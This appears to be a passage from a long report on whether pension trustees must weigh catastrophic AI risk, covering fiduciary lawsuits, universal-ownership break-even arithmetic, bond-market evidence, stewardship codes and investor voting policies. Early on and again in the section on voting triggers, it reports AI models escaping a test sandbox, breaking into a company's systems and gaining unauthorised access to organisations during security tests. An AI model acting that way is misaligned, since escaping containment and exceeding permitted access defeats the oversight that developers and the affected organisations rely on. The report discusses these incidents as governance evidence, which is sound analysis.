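CPP Investments announced an additional climate disclosure in August 2026, which Shift's *CPPIB’s climate disclosure shows a snapshot without a strategy* (2026) calls an apparent response to the lawsuit. In South Korea, 35 members of the national pension fund have sued three of its officials over coal investments. Ecojustice listed that case as pending in October 2025.

### The best claim over AI

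The strongest claimant today would probably be a young member of a British workplace scheme whose pension depends on her own account. Suppose the trustee invests that account in a global index fund, and its minutes do not discuss catastrophic AI risk. She would do best to sue the trustee itself and, like McVeigh, ask for information and recognition that the fund had to deal with the risk.

She would first have to show that the trustees knew about the risk or should have known. She could point to the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of three developers signed, and to Britain's draft guidance on systemic risks. Security incidents would also help her. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations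 during security tests, two of which had not noticed.

Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, described those incidents in Institutional Investor in the summer of 2026 and argued that failing to ask about frontier AI safety may be a breach of fiduciary duty. He argued that the duty has never required certainty about a risk, only that the risk be foreseeable and material. His article is an opinion column that cites no case law, so a court would give it little weight as law. It would be more useful as evidence that a pension trustee had publicly identified the problem.

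The trustees' lawyers would reply that a security breach is far from a catastrophe. They could add that Anthropic listed successfully about four months after its disclosure, so investors evidently did not regard such incidents as ruinous.

She would then have to say what prudent trustees would have done. They could have measured the fund's exposure, asked its managers how they assess and vote on AI safety, taken advice, and worked through a few ways an AI disaster could damage the portfolio. These steps cost little, so it would be hard to justify taking none of them.

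Recovering money would be much harder. Suppose she has £50,000 in her account, including £2,000 (4%) in Alphabet. One of Alphabet's models causes a serious incident and the shares fall by 30%, so she loses £600. To recover it, she must show that prudent trustees would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the loss. If she argues that they should have written to Alphabet, she must show that the letter would probably have stopped the incident, even though the founders control most of the votes. If she argues that they should have sold, she must show that every prudent board would have sold before the fall. She would also have to allow for any gains the account would have missed by selling.

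American claimants face a similar difficulty. Employees of the coal company Peabody Energy sued over a retirement plan that kept holding the company's shares as coal declined. According to Ecojustice, they lost because they had not said what the plan should have done instead. An AI catastrophe would cause a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit, but a judgment afterwards would come too late to do much good.

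### Where the claim would probably fail

Because the claimant has an individual pension account, she has a better chance of being allowed to sue than a member with a fixed pension would. The challenge to fossil fuel divestment in New York failed because the members who brought it had fixed pensions, and an appeal in 2025 did not revive it. The same reasoning would probably defeat an equivalent claim in New York. A member with a fixed pension could argue that a catastrophe might bankrupt both the fund and whoever guarantees it, but she would be asking the court to act on a distant and uncertain loss.

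Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe does not excuse trustees from considering the risk. Rest agreed to quantify climate risk only "to the extent possible", and British trustees may give weight to risks that nobody can measure. But if informed people disagree about whether the chance is negligible or alarming, a court will struggle to say that only one response was reasonable. Trustees who had read Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow, manageable change, for example, could decide to give catastrophe little weight.

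The lack of standard scenarios for AI adds to this problem. Climate claimants can point to scenarios from a network of central banks, and CPP Investments used one of them, a "hot house world" with no new climate policies. Without an equally accepted set for AI, the claimant cannot say that her trustees skipped a standard test. The Canadian case suggests that standard scenarios can also mislead if they produce a reassuring number that nobody questions. A few written scenarios with honest reasoning might serve trustees better than a precise estimate of loss.

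Under current law, the claimant has a respectable argument that her trustees had to consider the risk, a weaker one that they had to engage with Alphabet, and almost none that they had to vote for a particular proposal. In the cases discussed so far, only the American Airlines judge made an order about voting, and that order restricted what fiduciaries could do with their plans' votes. Walkate and Stewart think it exceptionally unlikely that fiduciary duty will come to require action where investors face no credible risk to their portfolios or lack effective tools, but accept that it might already require action on a material risk that investors can do something about. A claimant would therefore do better to ask for a specific step that would cost the fund little.

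Even winning a legal duty for trustees to consider AI risk might change little. Since 2006, British company directors have had to consider the environment when they make decisions, and lawyers still argue about how much weight they must give it, as Pension Policy International notes. Trustees could respond to the new duty by just adding a paragraph to their annual report. But it would force some boards to discuss AI risk for the first time, and a few might decide to act.

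### What a careful board could record

The Canadian lawyer Randy Bauslaugh argued in a 2021 opinion on climate risk that fiduciaries show loyalty and prudence through the process they use to make and manage investments. CCLI, a Canadian climate law group, draws practical advice from this that would also suit AI. Trustees should state that their purpose is financial, match the period they examine to the ages of their members, test the advice they receive, and write down their assumptions and the reasons for their decision.

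For AI, the record could begin with how much the fund has invested in each developer and its main suppliers, through which managers, and who votes the shares. It could then describe at least two scenarios and how each would affect the members' money. These might be a cyberattack on payment systems and an accident at a single developer that leads governments to restrict the whole industry. The trustees should hear from someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and someone who doubts it, and note where the two disagree.

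They could also put some of Calvello's questions to their managers or to the companies. He suggests asking who outside a company can verify its safety controls, how quickly the fund would learn that a control had failed, and whether anyone has the authority to halt a model's deployment and has ever used it. They should also record any refusal to answer.

A board that decides to act might write: "A serious incident could reduce the value of our largest holding. Asking for independent testing will take about two days of staff time, and we will ask jointly with other funds." A board that decides against acting might write: "We accept that the risk is real, but we hold a very small stake in a company its founders control. We think a letter would achieve little, and we will rely on our manager, whose policy we have read." Either board would have a good defence if its statements were true and its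 papers supported them. Both should also set a review date and list events that would bring it forward, such as a serious incident at a developer they hold shares in or a ruling in the Canadian case.

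## Does a diversified investor gain when one AI company becomes safer?

Trustees who press Alphabet to be safer for the sake of their whole portfolio are claiming that the portfolio will gain financially, and they could be wrong. If Alphabet delays a model for six months, it loses revenue, and the fund loses money as a shareholder. The fund gains overall only if the delay lowers the chance of a disaster enough to outweigh that loss.

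Legal scholars developed this reasoning mostly for climate change. It starts from the fact that a large pension fund owns a small piece of almost every big listed company.

### The universal owner

In 1996 the corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow suggested that pension funds could care about pollution and retraining, even where the owner of a single company would find them too expensive to address. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in 2000. They describe a universal owner as an investor with such a broad sample of the economy that it "bears the costs of any shortfall in economic efficiency" (quoted in Gosling 2024, *Universal Owners and Climate Change*). If a chemical works saves money by polluting a river, its owner gains, but a universal owner also owns the brewery downstream, which now has to clean its water.

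The legal scholar Madison Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) that a diversified investor should want a company to stop causing harm if the investor's share of the cost is smaller than the benefit to the rest of its portfolio. In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and each company's shares fall by 20%. BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion. A well-known climate model puts the damage avoided across the rest of the portfolio at $9.7 billion, after discounting a century of benefits at 7% a year. On those figures, BlackRock's clients would gain a net $3.4 billion.

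Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of investment risk. Diversification protects investors from risks that affect one company. If Burger King wins customers from McDonald's, an index fund that owns both is hardly affected. Diversification cannot remove systematic risks, which affect most of the portfolio at once, so Gordon thinks index fund managers should concentrate on those. The clearest example is the failure of a large bank. Lehman Brothers' collapse damaged entire portfolios, so a diversified investor might support a cautious bank board against an activist who wants bigger risks and higher returns. Gordon concedes that no oil company could cause a comparable shock alone, which weakens the argument for pressing any one of them.

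A frontier AI developer could resemble either Lehman or an oil company. If a single company's model could cause a disaster, the company is like Lehman, and making it safer removes some of the portfolio's risk. If the danger comes from many companies releasing more capable systems, one company's restraint may achieve as little as one oil company's. A fund that writes only to Alphabet is assuming that at least some of the risk comes from Alphabet alone.

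### How much safer is safe enough?

Condon's test becomes a simple formula for AI. The cost to the portfolio is the company's weight in it, multiplied by the share of the company's value that the precaution destroys. The expected benefit is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of the portfolio that a catastrophe would destroy. The precaution pays if the benefit is larger than the cost, which means:

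**fall in probability > (portfolio weight × share of company value lost) ÷ share of portfolio lost in a catastrophe**

Suppose a $10 billion fund has 4%, or $400 million, in Alphabet. A precaution that reduces Alphabet's value by 10% costs the fund $40 million. If a catastrophe would destroy 40% of the portfolio, or $4 billion, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth $40 million in expected value. The fund therefore breaks even if the precaution lowers the probability by one percentage point over the period the trustees are considering, and gains if it lowers it by more.

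Now suppose someone owns only Alphabet shares, and a catastrophe would make them worthless. The same precaution costs this person 10% of their wealth, so it must cut the probability of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. If it cuts the probability by more than one point but less than ten, it helps the fund but hurts the single-company owner. Alphabet's founders presumably have much of their wealth in the company, so they are closer to the single-company owner's position.

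The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions. The table shows it for a company that makes up 4% of the portfolio.

| Share of the company's value lost | Catastrophe destroys 10% of the portfolio | Catastrophe destroys 40% | Catastrophe destroys everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 12 points | 3 points | 1.2 points |

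A precaution cannot remove more risk than there is. If a catastrophe would destroy 40% of the portfolio, a trustee who thinks Alphabet has a 0.5% chance of causing one over the next ten years could not justify the precaution that costs Alphabet 10% of its value, even if that precaution worked perfectly. The same trustee could easily justify independent testing that costs Alphabet 1% of its value, because the testing only has to lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. Trustees who disagree widely about AI risk can therefore still agree on inexpensive requests.

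Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand change in the probability of an event that has never happened. Even climate models, which draw on far more data, may be badly wrong. According to ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Condon argued in a 2025 lecture that the model behind the BlackRock example severely underestimates catastrophic damage because it leaves out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets. There is no generally accepted model for AI. The formula is still useful because trustees who use it have to state what they believe, and a colleague can then ask why.

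The formula also leaves out how AI might benefit the rest of the portfolio. Banks, retailers and drug companies may earn more if they get better models sooner. If the precaution delays those gains and reduces the value of the other 96% of the portfolio by half a percent, the total cost to the fund rises from $40 million to $88 million. The break-even fall then rises from 1 point to 2.2 points. Investors who worry most about moving too slowly on AI probably have a cost like this in mind. It hardly affects the case for requesting published test results, but it could easily outweigh the case for a long pause.

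### When rivals take up the risk

If Alphabet delays a dangerous model, another company may release a similar one. If rivals add back half of the risk that Alphabet avoids, Alphabet has to cut its own contribution by two points to lower the total risk by one, so the break-even fall doubles. If rivals add back all of it, the fund has paid $40 million for no reduction in risk. The delay could even make a catastrophe more likely if customers move to a more careless developer.

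The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock made this objection to Condon's oil example, and Gordon accepts that it makes the example fragile. Other producers, including state-owned ones, could replace the oil that Exxon leaves in the ground. On Condon's figures, BlackRock's clients would lose money if producers outside the portfolio replaced more than about 35% of Exxon's production cut.

Displacement can also offset some of a diversified fund's loss, because some of the business that Alphabet loses may go to Microsoft or Amazon, which the fund also owns. If they capture half of the value that Alphabet loses, the precaution costs the fund $20 million instead of $40 million. Even if half the risk moves to rivals, Alphabet then has to cut its own contribution by only one point for the fund to break even. The offset is much smaller if the business goes to a private company such as OpenAI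 or to a developer owned by a foreign state.

A precaution that binds all the large listed companies at once avoids much of the problem, because none of them can take on the risk that another avoids, though companies outside the group still can. If the seven AI companies and suppliers that make up about a fifth of a world index all lose 10% of their value, the portfolio loses 2%, and the probability of catastrophe has to fall by five percentage points to make up for the loss. That is the same rate as for Alphabet alone, one point for every 4% of the portfolio affected.

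For this reason, a universal owner should often prefer regulation to a promise from one company. Gordon notes that a diversified investor may favour rules that target systematic risk even if they lower returns on part of the portfolio. Walkate and Stewart consider lobbying for better public policy to be investors' best tool. A fund could seek both, for example by asking Alphabet to accept outside testing and to support a law that requires it of all AI developers.

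### How much of the harm does a portfolio feel?

Roberto Tallarita, the most thorough critic of universal ownership, concludes in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that index funds have weak reasons to try to act as stewards of the climate. "Portfolio primacy" means putting the value of the whole portfolio ahead of the value of any one company. Several of his objections apply to AI, though not all equally.

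Much of the economy is outside index funds' influence. They own no shares in private companies, and insiders control many of the public ones. Tallarita estimates that companies whose insiders own more than 5% of the shares account for two-thirds of the total value of 253 listed coal, oil and gas companies. The same limits apply to frontier AI developers, since OpenAI is private and founders control Alphabet.

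A portfolio's value also reflects harm to big companies much better than harm to people. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's population but produce 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. According to ECGI, Condon's 2025 lecture compared BlackRock's own exposure to climate losses, about $8.2 billion, with the damage its investments do to the world, which could exceed $900 billion. An investor who bears less than 1% of the harm will ask for far less caution than would be best for society.

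The same bias would apply to AI. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals in a poor country, for example, few of the victims' losses would reach a pension fund in Ohio. An engineered pandemic would spread across borders, so a universal owner has a stronger reason to care about the worst outcomes than about many smaller ones. Even then, the 40% loss in the formula covers only the fall in share prices and omits most of what people would suffer.

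Tallarita shows that the amount an index fund should pay for a distant benefit depends heavily on its discount rate. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the world economy, and a climate measure would produce $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the fund should pay up to $809 million for that measure in 2023. At 7%, which is closer to what shareholders expect to earn, it should pay no more than $2 million.

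This objection is much weaker for AI. If the $1 trillion benefit comes ten years from now, the fund should pay about $8.2 billion at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%. The rate still matters, but it no longer determines the answer. People who expect dangerous AI within a decade or two can therefore argue from universal ownership more easily than climate campaigners can, although they have less evidence for the size of the danger.

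Tallarita also worries that faith in index funds could make matters worse, because citizens who think BlackRock is dealing with climate change may be less willing to accept painful regulation. Nobody seems to rely on index funds to prevent an AI catastrophe yet, but this would become a real concern if developers started citing their shareholders' approval as a reason not to regulate them.

### Why a manager gains less than its clients

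An asset manager gains much less from engagement than its clients do. A manager with $1 trillion under management and a fee of 0.05% earns $500 million a year. If its engagement makes the portfolio worth $1 billion more, the clients keep almost all of that, and the manager's fee rises by about $0.5 million a year, out of which it has to pay for the research and meetings. Competing managers hold the same shares, so their clients also gain without paying for any of the work.

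Gordon acknowledges that index funds' tiny fees leave little money for engagement. Managers should therefore mostly react to other shareholders' proposals, and could say in advance what sort they would support. On AI, a manager could, at very little cost, publish a paragraph on when it will vote for independent safety testing and let a religious order or a pension fund file the proposals.

A manager's clients also have different interests. The manager owes its duties to each fund separately, and the funds hold different shares. Suppose a manager runs a technology fund with 20% of its money in Alphabet alongside its global index fund. If a catastrophe would also destroy 40% of the technology fund, the 10% precaution must lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points to pay for itself in that fund, against one point in the index fund. If it lowers the risk by three points, it helps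 the index fund's clients and hurts the technology fund's. Tallarita looked at the 20 index funds of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street with the largest Exxon holdings, and estimated that many would lose money on a climate measure that benefited the market as a whole.

Directors and controlling shareholders have duties of their own, which makes the conflict worse. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that portfolio reasoning brings all these duties into conflict and will therefore fail to achieve ambitious social goals. Gosling reports Kahan and Rock's argument that corporate law is built around the single company. Replying to them in *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) accepts that managers face limits on deep engagement but argues that law and practice have already moved away from a single-company view. According to ECGI, Condon responds that courts give directors wide discretion.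 A board is unlikely to lose in court if it adopts a safety measure after careful thought and can connect it to the company's strategy or reputation.

Pension funds have fewer of these conflicts. As Condon points out, a pension fund pays all its members from one pool, so they all have the same portfolio. This is less true of schemes where members choose their own funds. A pension fund also keeps the whole gain instead of a small fraction of it. Suppose the precaution at Alphabet would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. It would then be worth $80 million to the $10 billion fund, or $40 million after the cost. A letter with one chance in a thousand of bringing this about has an expected value of $40,000, far more than the cost of two days of staff time. A letter with one chance in a million is worth only $40, which doesn't justify the staff time.

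Pension funds also have an incentive to leave the work to others, since a fund that never writes to Alphabet gains just as much if the precaution is adopted. Splitting the cost of one well-prepared request among several funds would help. A fund that delegates its voting could also write the request into its contract with the manager, which fits Gosling's view that universal ownership has to start with asset owners.

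Investors have already voted down proposals to adopt portfolio reasoning formally. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a comment on the Meta case, explains that a Delaware company can choose to serve diversified shareholders. One way is to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Rissman recounts that the Shareholder Commons, a campaign group, proposed this at 15 companies in 2021. Support was generally 2% to 3%, with a high of 12% at Yelp. The votes suggest that few investors were willing to give up much for portfolio reasoning, though they do not prove that investors reject the theory, because conversion changes a lot about a company.

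### Two tests for a fund

Gosling sets two conditions for universal ownership to justify acting on a risk. There must be a credible, evidence-based path from reducing the risk to better risk-adjusted returns across the whole portfolio. Investors must also have tools that can reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs.

Gosling applied these tests to the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, which many large investors had adopted, and doubted that it passed either. Studies that the UN's climate panel reviewed found that keeping warming below 2°C instead of 3°C would make the world economy 2% to 13% larger in 2100. Lowering the limit from 2°C to 1.5°C added a median of only about 2%. Gosling therefore thinks investors can defend modest climate goals more easily than very ambitious ones, although the danger of runaway warming is a good reason to have some goal.

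A request for outside evaluation of Alphabet's models has a reasonable chance of passing both tests. A serious incident would plausibly hurt the portfolio, the evaluation would cost little, and Alphabet could carry it out without waiting for anyone else. A demand that Alphabet stop training larger models would probably not pass, because it would cost much more and rivals could carry on. That might change if all the major developers were willing to stop together. The best evidence on how far engagement changes companies comes from climate campaigns.

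Gosling also describes a political problem. Once investors accept that a systemic risk justifies pressure, campaigners have a reason to call their own cause a systemic risk. A book by Hawley and a co-author lists climate change, antimicrobial resistance, gender diversity, mining safety and artificial intelligence. Conservatives suspect that the theory is a way to bring progressive causes into investing. A fund that wants its concern about AI to be believed should be able to name a risk it considered and rejected because the financial case for acting on it was too weak.

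### What if nobody survives?

If a catastrophe destroys the whole portfolio instead of 40% of it, the 10% precaution needs to cut the probability of catastrophe by only 0.4 percentage points, instead of 1, to break even. When the catastrophe is extinction, this lower threshold strengthens the argument less than it seems to, because a pension fund exists to pay pensions and no one would be left to receive them.

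One could conclude that trustees should ignore extinction and count only disasters that leave members alive and poorer. The precaution will have cost the fund 0.4% of its assets if the members survive, and if they die, the fund's balance makes no difference to them.

Alternatively, one can estimate how much pension the members can expect to receive, seen from today. Suppose the precaution lowers the probability of extinction before they retire from 5% to 4%. Their chance of drawing a pension rises from 95% to 96%, which more than makes up for a fund that is 0.4% smaller. The arithmetic is correct, but pension funds don't normally count their members' survival as a gain. A fund with fixed pensions has to pay for every extra year that its members live, so its actuaries treat longer lives as a cost.

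Members would want the precaution mainly because they want to live, but that reason is legally awkward for a trustee. A fund can instead base its case on disasters that people survive. Many of the same precautions would also make extinction less likely, so the fund does not have to settle whether a trustee can act on members' wish to survive.

Extinction risk could still affect members' money while they are alive. If investors came to expect that humanity might not last, they would pay less today for shares and bonds that pay out decades from now, and a fund that sold assets to pay pensions would get less for them. A precaution that made extinction less likely would then raise the value of almost everything the fund owns. (A fund with fixed pensions would keep less of this gain, because the same change would raise the present cost of the pensions it owes.)

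However, investors would not single out the company responsible. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) assumes that payments after human extinction are worth nothing to investors. If so, a higher chance of extinction reduces the price of all payments due in a given year by the same proportion, and Alphabet's expected profits for 2050 would lose no more of their value than a water company's. Alphabet's share price would therefore put little pressure on its managers to avoid this risk, and a diversified owner who cares about it would have to raise it with them directly.

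### Do markets price the risk?

All of this assumes that investors take the possibility seriously enough to change what they pay. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence of this in interest rates. People who expect to be either dead or extremely rich in 30 years have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers must offer more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In 2023 real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so the economists concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

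Trustees have less reason to worry about AI if markets are right about its risks, but there are several reasons to doubt that interest rates reveal much about those risks. An investor who expects extinction cannot easily profit from being right, because the bet pays off in time only if others come to share the fear first. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on rates is less clear than the argument assumes. Rates could also rise for a reason unrelated to extinction. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives, because the wealthy will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers, and finds that this competition raises interest rates substantially.

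Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields before and after 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. The result held when they left out individual releases and controlled for other economic news.

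So investors do seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if each new model made them more afraid of extinction. On the simplest model, an average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had shown that "doom" and "bliss" affect prices identically, because money stops mattering in both.

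Other explanations are possible. AI may enrich wealthy households that save a lot and buy bonds, or it may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Fear of a disaster that people survive can also lower yields, since investors will pay more for a bond that still pays out when other assets have collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi find that greater uncertainty about consumption plays little role in their simple model, but say they cannot distinguish among the broader explanations with their data.

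Calm markets are weak evidence that AI is safe. Trustees cannot tell from bond yields whether investors fear extinction or hope for great abundance, and they cannot tell from share prices which developer is more reckless. They will therefore have to choose their own probability for the formula and check whether the request still makes sense if that probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

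## What do stewardship codes and investors' own policies say about AI?

Fund staff will follow the fund's voting policy when they vote at Alphabet, and few trustees will calculate a break-even probability first. If the policy does not cover AI, staff will fall back on its general rules about directors or on a proxy adviser's recommendation. Many funds have also signed a stewardship code, a set of voluntary principles that signatories agree to follow and report on. A fund's concern about AI is therefore unlikely to affect its votes until somebody writes it into one of these documents.

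### What investors promise when they sign a code

The UK Stewardship Code 2026, run by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors and corporate reporting, took effect in January 2026. Nearly 300 asset owners, asset managers and advisers had signed the 2020 version by 2025. That version defined stewardship as managing capital to create long-term value for clients and beneficiaries, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The FRC dropped that ending in 2026. Signatories now aim "to create long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries".

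The new definition makes little difference to a fund concerned about AI, though campaigners complained that it was narrower. Signatories must still report how they identify and respond to market-wide and systemic risks, which would include an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy. The new definition also fits better with fiduciary duty because it makes clear whose interests come first.

Signatories to the UK Stewardship Code describe their policies every four years and report their activities and the results every year. British asset managers with institutional clients must disclose whether they commit to the code or explain what they do instead. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reads the reports and keeps investors whose reports fall short off its public list, but no one fines investors for poor stewardship. The FRC judges how well signatories explain their work and lets them choose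 which risks to address, so a fund could stay on the list for years without raising AI.

Investors who accept Japan's Stewardship Code, which the Financial Services Agency last revised in 2025, must follow each principle or publish a reason for departing from it, an approach known as "comply or explain". The code ties stewardship to the value and sustainable growth of individual companies. A Japanese fund can easily use it to ask a company about a risk to that company, but it gives less support for raising harm that the company could cause to the fund's other holdings.

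Two international sets of principles are looser. The International Corporate Governance Network, an investor association, publishes seven Global Stewardship Principles as a model for national codes. Investors can endorse them, but no one grades their reports. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a UN-backed network of about 5,000 investors and service providers. Members promise, among other things, to be active owners and to include environmental, social and governance issues in their ownership policies. Most investor members must report every year, and the PRI can expel those that fail to report or to meet its minimum standards.

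None of the four mentions AI in its principles, but signatories can still act on it because all four are broad enough to cover any risk to long-term value. Abrams, who leads the PRI's work on human rights, social and governance issues, argues that many of the questions investors need to ask about AI are not new, since they concern governance, accountability and risk management. This is true of a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, but less true of a company whose engineers find out what a model can do only after training it.

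### What would cost a director a vote

*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the American corporate accountability campaign group Majority Action, examined investors' voting policies in February 2026. None of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their policies. The brief also cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96% reported actively investing in AI-related opportunities.

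We cannot tell how an investor votes on AI from a policy that doesn't mention it. *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) reports that in one study Fidelity, one of the largest US managers, backed more than 70% of the AI-related shareholder resolutions it voted on, while Vanguard and State Street backed none. When a manager's policy omits AI, neither companies nor pension funds choosing between managers can know in advance what the manager expects of companies.

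Two smaller funds, the San Francisco Employees' Retirement System and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission, were the first US public pension funds to include AI in their rules on electing directors. San Francisco expects boards to disclose how they oversee AI and how directors keep up with it. The fund generally does not base votes on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless there has been a material incident. It may vote against the responsible directors if there is evidence that poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". Vermont reviews directors case by case after shareholders have suffered a material impact.

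San Francisco's wording closely follows the 2025 guidelines of the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, so investors that took Glass Lewis's standard recommendations had much the same rule without writing one. They will soon have to write their own because, according to Majority Action, Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard guidelines after the 2026 voting season. Majority Action also reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced proxy advisers with internal AI systems. It warns that such systems may struggle with system-level risks if they are trained mainly on conventional financial measures and past votes. A manager with no policy on AI risk would be giving its system very little guidance on the subject.

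Railpen, which runs the pension scheme for Britain's railway workers, takes a wider view of harm. Its 2025 policy lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses, and Railpen expects companies to answer for social and environmental effects "across the AI value chain". It will consider voting against the director responsible if a company has not met Railpen's expectations and there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, even if shareholders have not lost money. It will also consider supporting shareholder resolutions on subjects such as board oversight and human rights risks, so it can act before any harm occurs.

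Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager Legal & General published AI expectations for companies in 2023. Legal & General wants each company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI, educate the board at least once a year, and identify its high-risk systems. Norges Bank wants companies to be able to explain how their AI systems "align with human values and intent". It also wants independent verification, regular audits, and extra controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society.

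The table compares the wording that Majority Action collected, most of it from 2023 to 2025.

| Investor | What could lead to a vote against a director | Closest approach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Poor AI oversight that has materially harmed shareholders | Any "material risks" from developing or using AI |
| Vermont | Poor AI oversight that has materially affected shareholders | Responsible development, including ethical implications |
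| Railpen | Unmet expectations, egregious social impact and inadequate governance together | Harm to society from developing or using AI |
| Norges Bank | No AI trigger in the wording collected | Human control, severe risks to society, independent verification |
| Legal & General | No AI trigger in the wording collected | High-risk systems and outside assessment |
| 25 largest US managers | Nothing specific to AI | No mention of AI |

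### Waiting for the harm

The triggers in the San Francisco, Vermont and Railpen policies are all met only after damage has occurred. This is reasonable for most corporate failures. A fund with thousands of holdings can't inspect every company's AI controls, so it waits for evidence of a failure and then replaces or embarrasses the people responsible. The company usually survives, and other boards learn from what happened. After a catastrophe, there might be much less to learn from, and the fund's members would already have suffered the loss that stewardship was supposed to prevent.

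Investors applying these rules might not act on a serious warning. If Anthropic had already been listed when it disclosed its models' three break-ins during security tests, San Francisco's fund would have needed evidence of material harm to shareholders, which would have been hard to find in a company worth about $2 trillion a few months later. Railpen would have needed an egregious social impact, and the break-ins probably would not qualify because they apparently did little lasting damage. Neither fund's AI rule would probably have led to a vote against anyone, although the incident was the kind of early evidence that people who fear loss of control over AI are looking for.

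A fund could set an earlier trigger, for example by voting against the chair of the responsible committee if a developer releases a frontier model without independent testing for dangerous abilities. That rule would apply to very few companies, so it would take little staff time. But in a state such as Florida it would be harder to defend than San Francisco's rule, because the fund would have to explain why missing tests were a financial risk before anyone had lost money.

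Vermont's guidelines separately allow votes against directors over systemic risk. The commission might be able to use that provision instead of its AI rule if it classed catastrophic AI risk as systemic. Majority Action notes that Vermont's AI wording treats AI as a risk to individual companies, so the commission would first have to change how it views AI.

Majority Action attributes American funds' caution to narrow readings of fiduciary duty, political attacks on ESG investing and the lack of federal AI rules. European funds have broader duties and can cite an EU law on AI. The group expects state laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois to help American funds, since a trustee can always ask whether a company is complying with the law.

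Investors' approach to AI has shown some signs of change since February. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a consultancy's August review of 65 major investment managers, called AI "a core item on the investor stewardship agenda". Investors still focus on boards. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, based on talks in late 2025 with stewardship leaders at institutions managing $55 trillion, found that investors wanted clear explanations of who oversees AI and how directors educate themselves about it. Such explanations would not necessarily show whether a company's models are dangerous.

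### Sixty-four investors and 76 companies

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is the largest organised attempt to press technology companies on AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, convened it in 2022. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition grew from 32 investors with $6.9 trillion in assets to 64 with $11.3 trillion by November 2025. The asset managers Boston Common, Fidelity International, Candriam and Amundi lead the investors, and 14 civil society groups also belong.

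At first the coalition asked companies only to publish ethical principles for AI. Since 2024 it has made four requests:

- publish principles for developing, deploying or buying AI
- show strong governance and oversight of AI
- explain how the company puts its principles into practice, down to individual products and services
- assess the effects of AI, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses

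Small groups of investors write to a company, ask for a meeting and compare its answers with the Alliance's data. By the end of November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies they had approached (68%) had responded in some way, and 31 (41%) had agreed to meet. The share that agreed to meet is the more useful figure.

In the coalition's first phase, 19 of the 44 companies it targeted published AI principles for the first time. Some of them told the coalition privately that investor pressure had prompted or hastened the decision. The Alliance also found that companies investors had approached were more likely to publish new principles. This correlation is difficult to interpret because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two months after the coalition launched, and many companies would have written AI principles in the following year without hearing from a shareholder. The companies' private statements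 are better evidence, though they show influence over the least demanding of the four requests.

Progress on the others has been slower. Of the 200 companies the Alliance assesses, the number with a formal AI governance body, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 to 41 between 2023 and 2024. But the share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%. By early 2026, 38% of major technology companies had published principles, but none had disclosed the results of a human rights impact assessment, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI’s Human Rights Blind Spot*.

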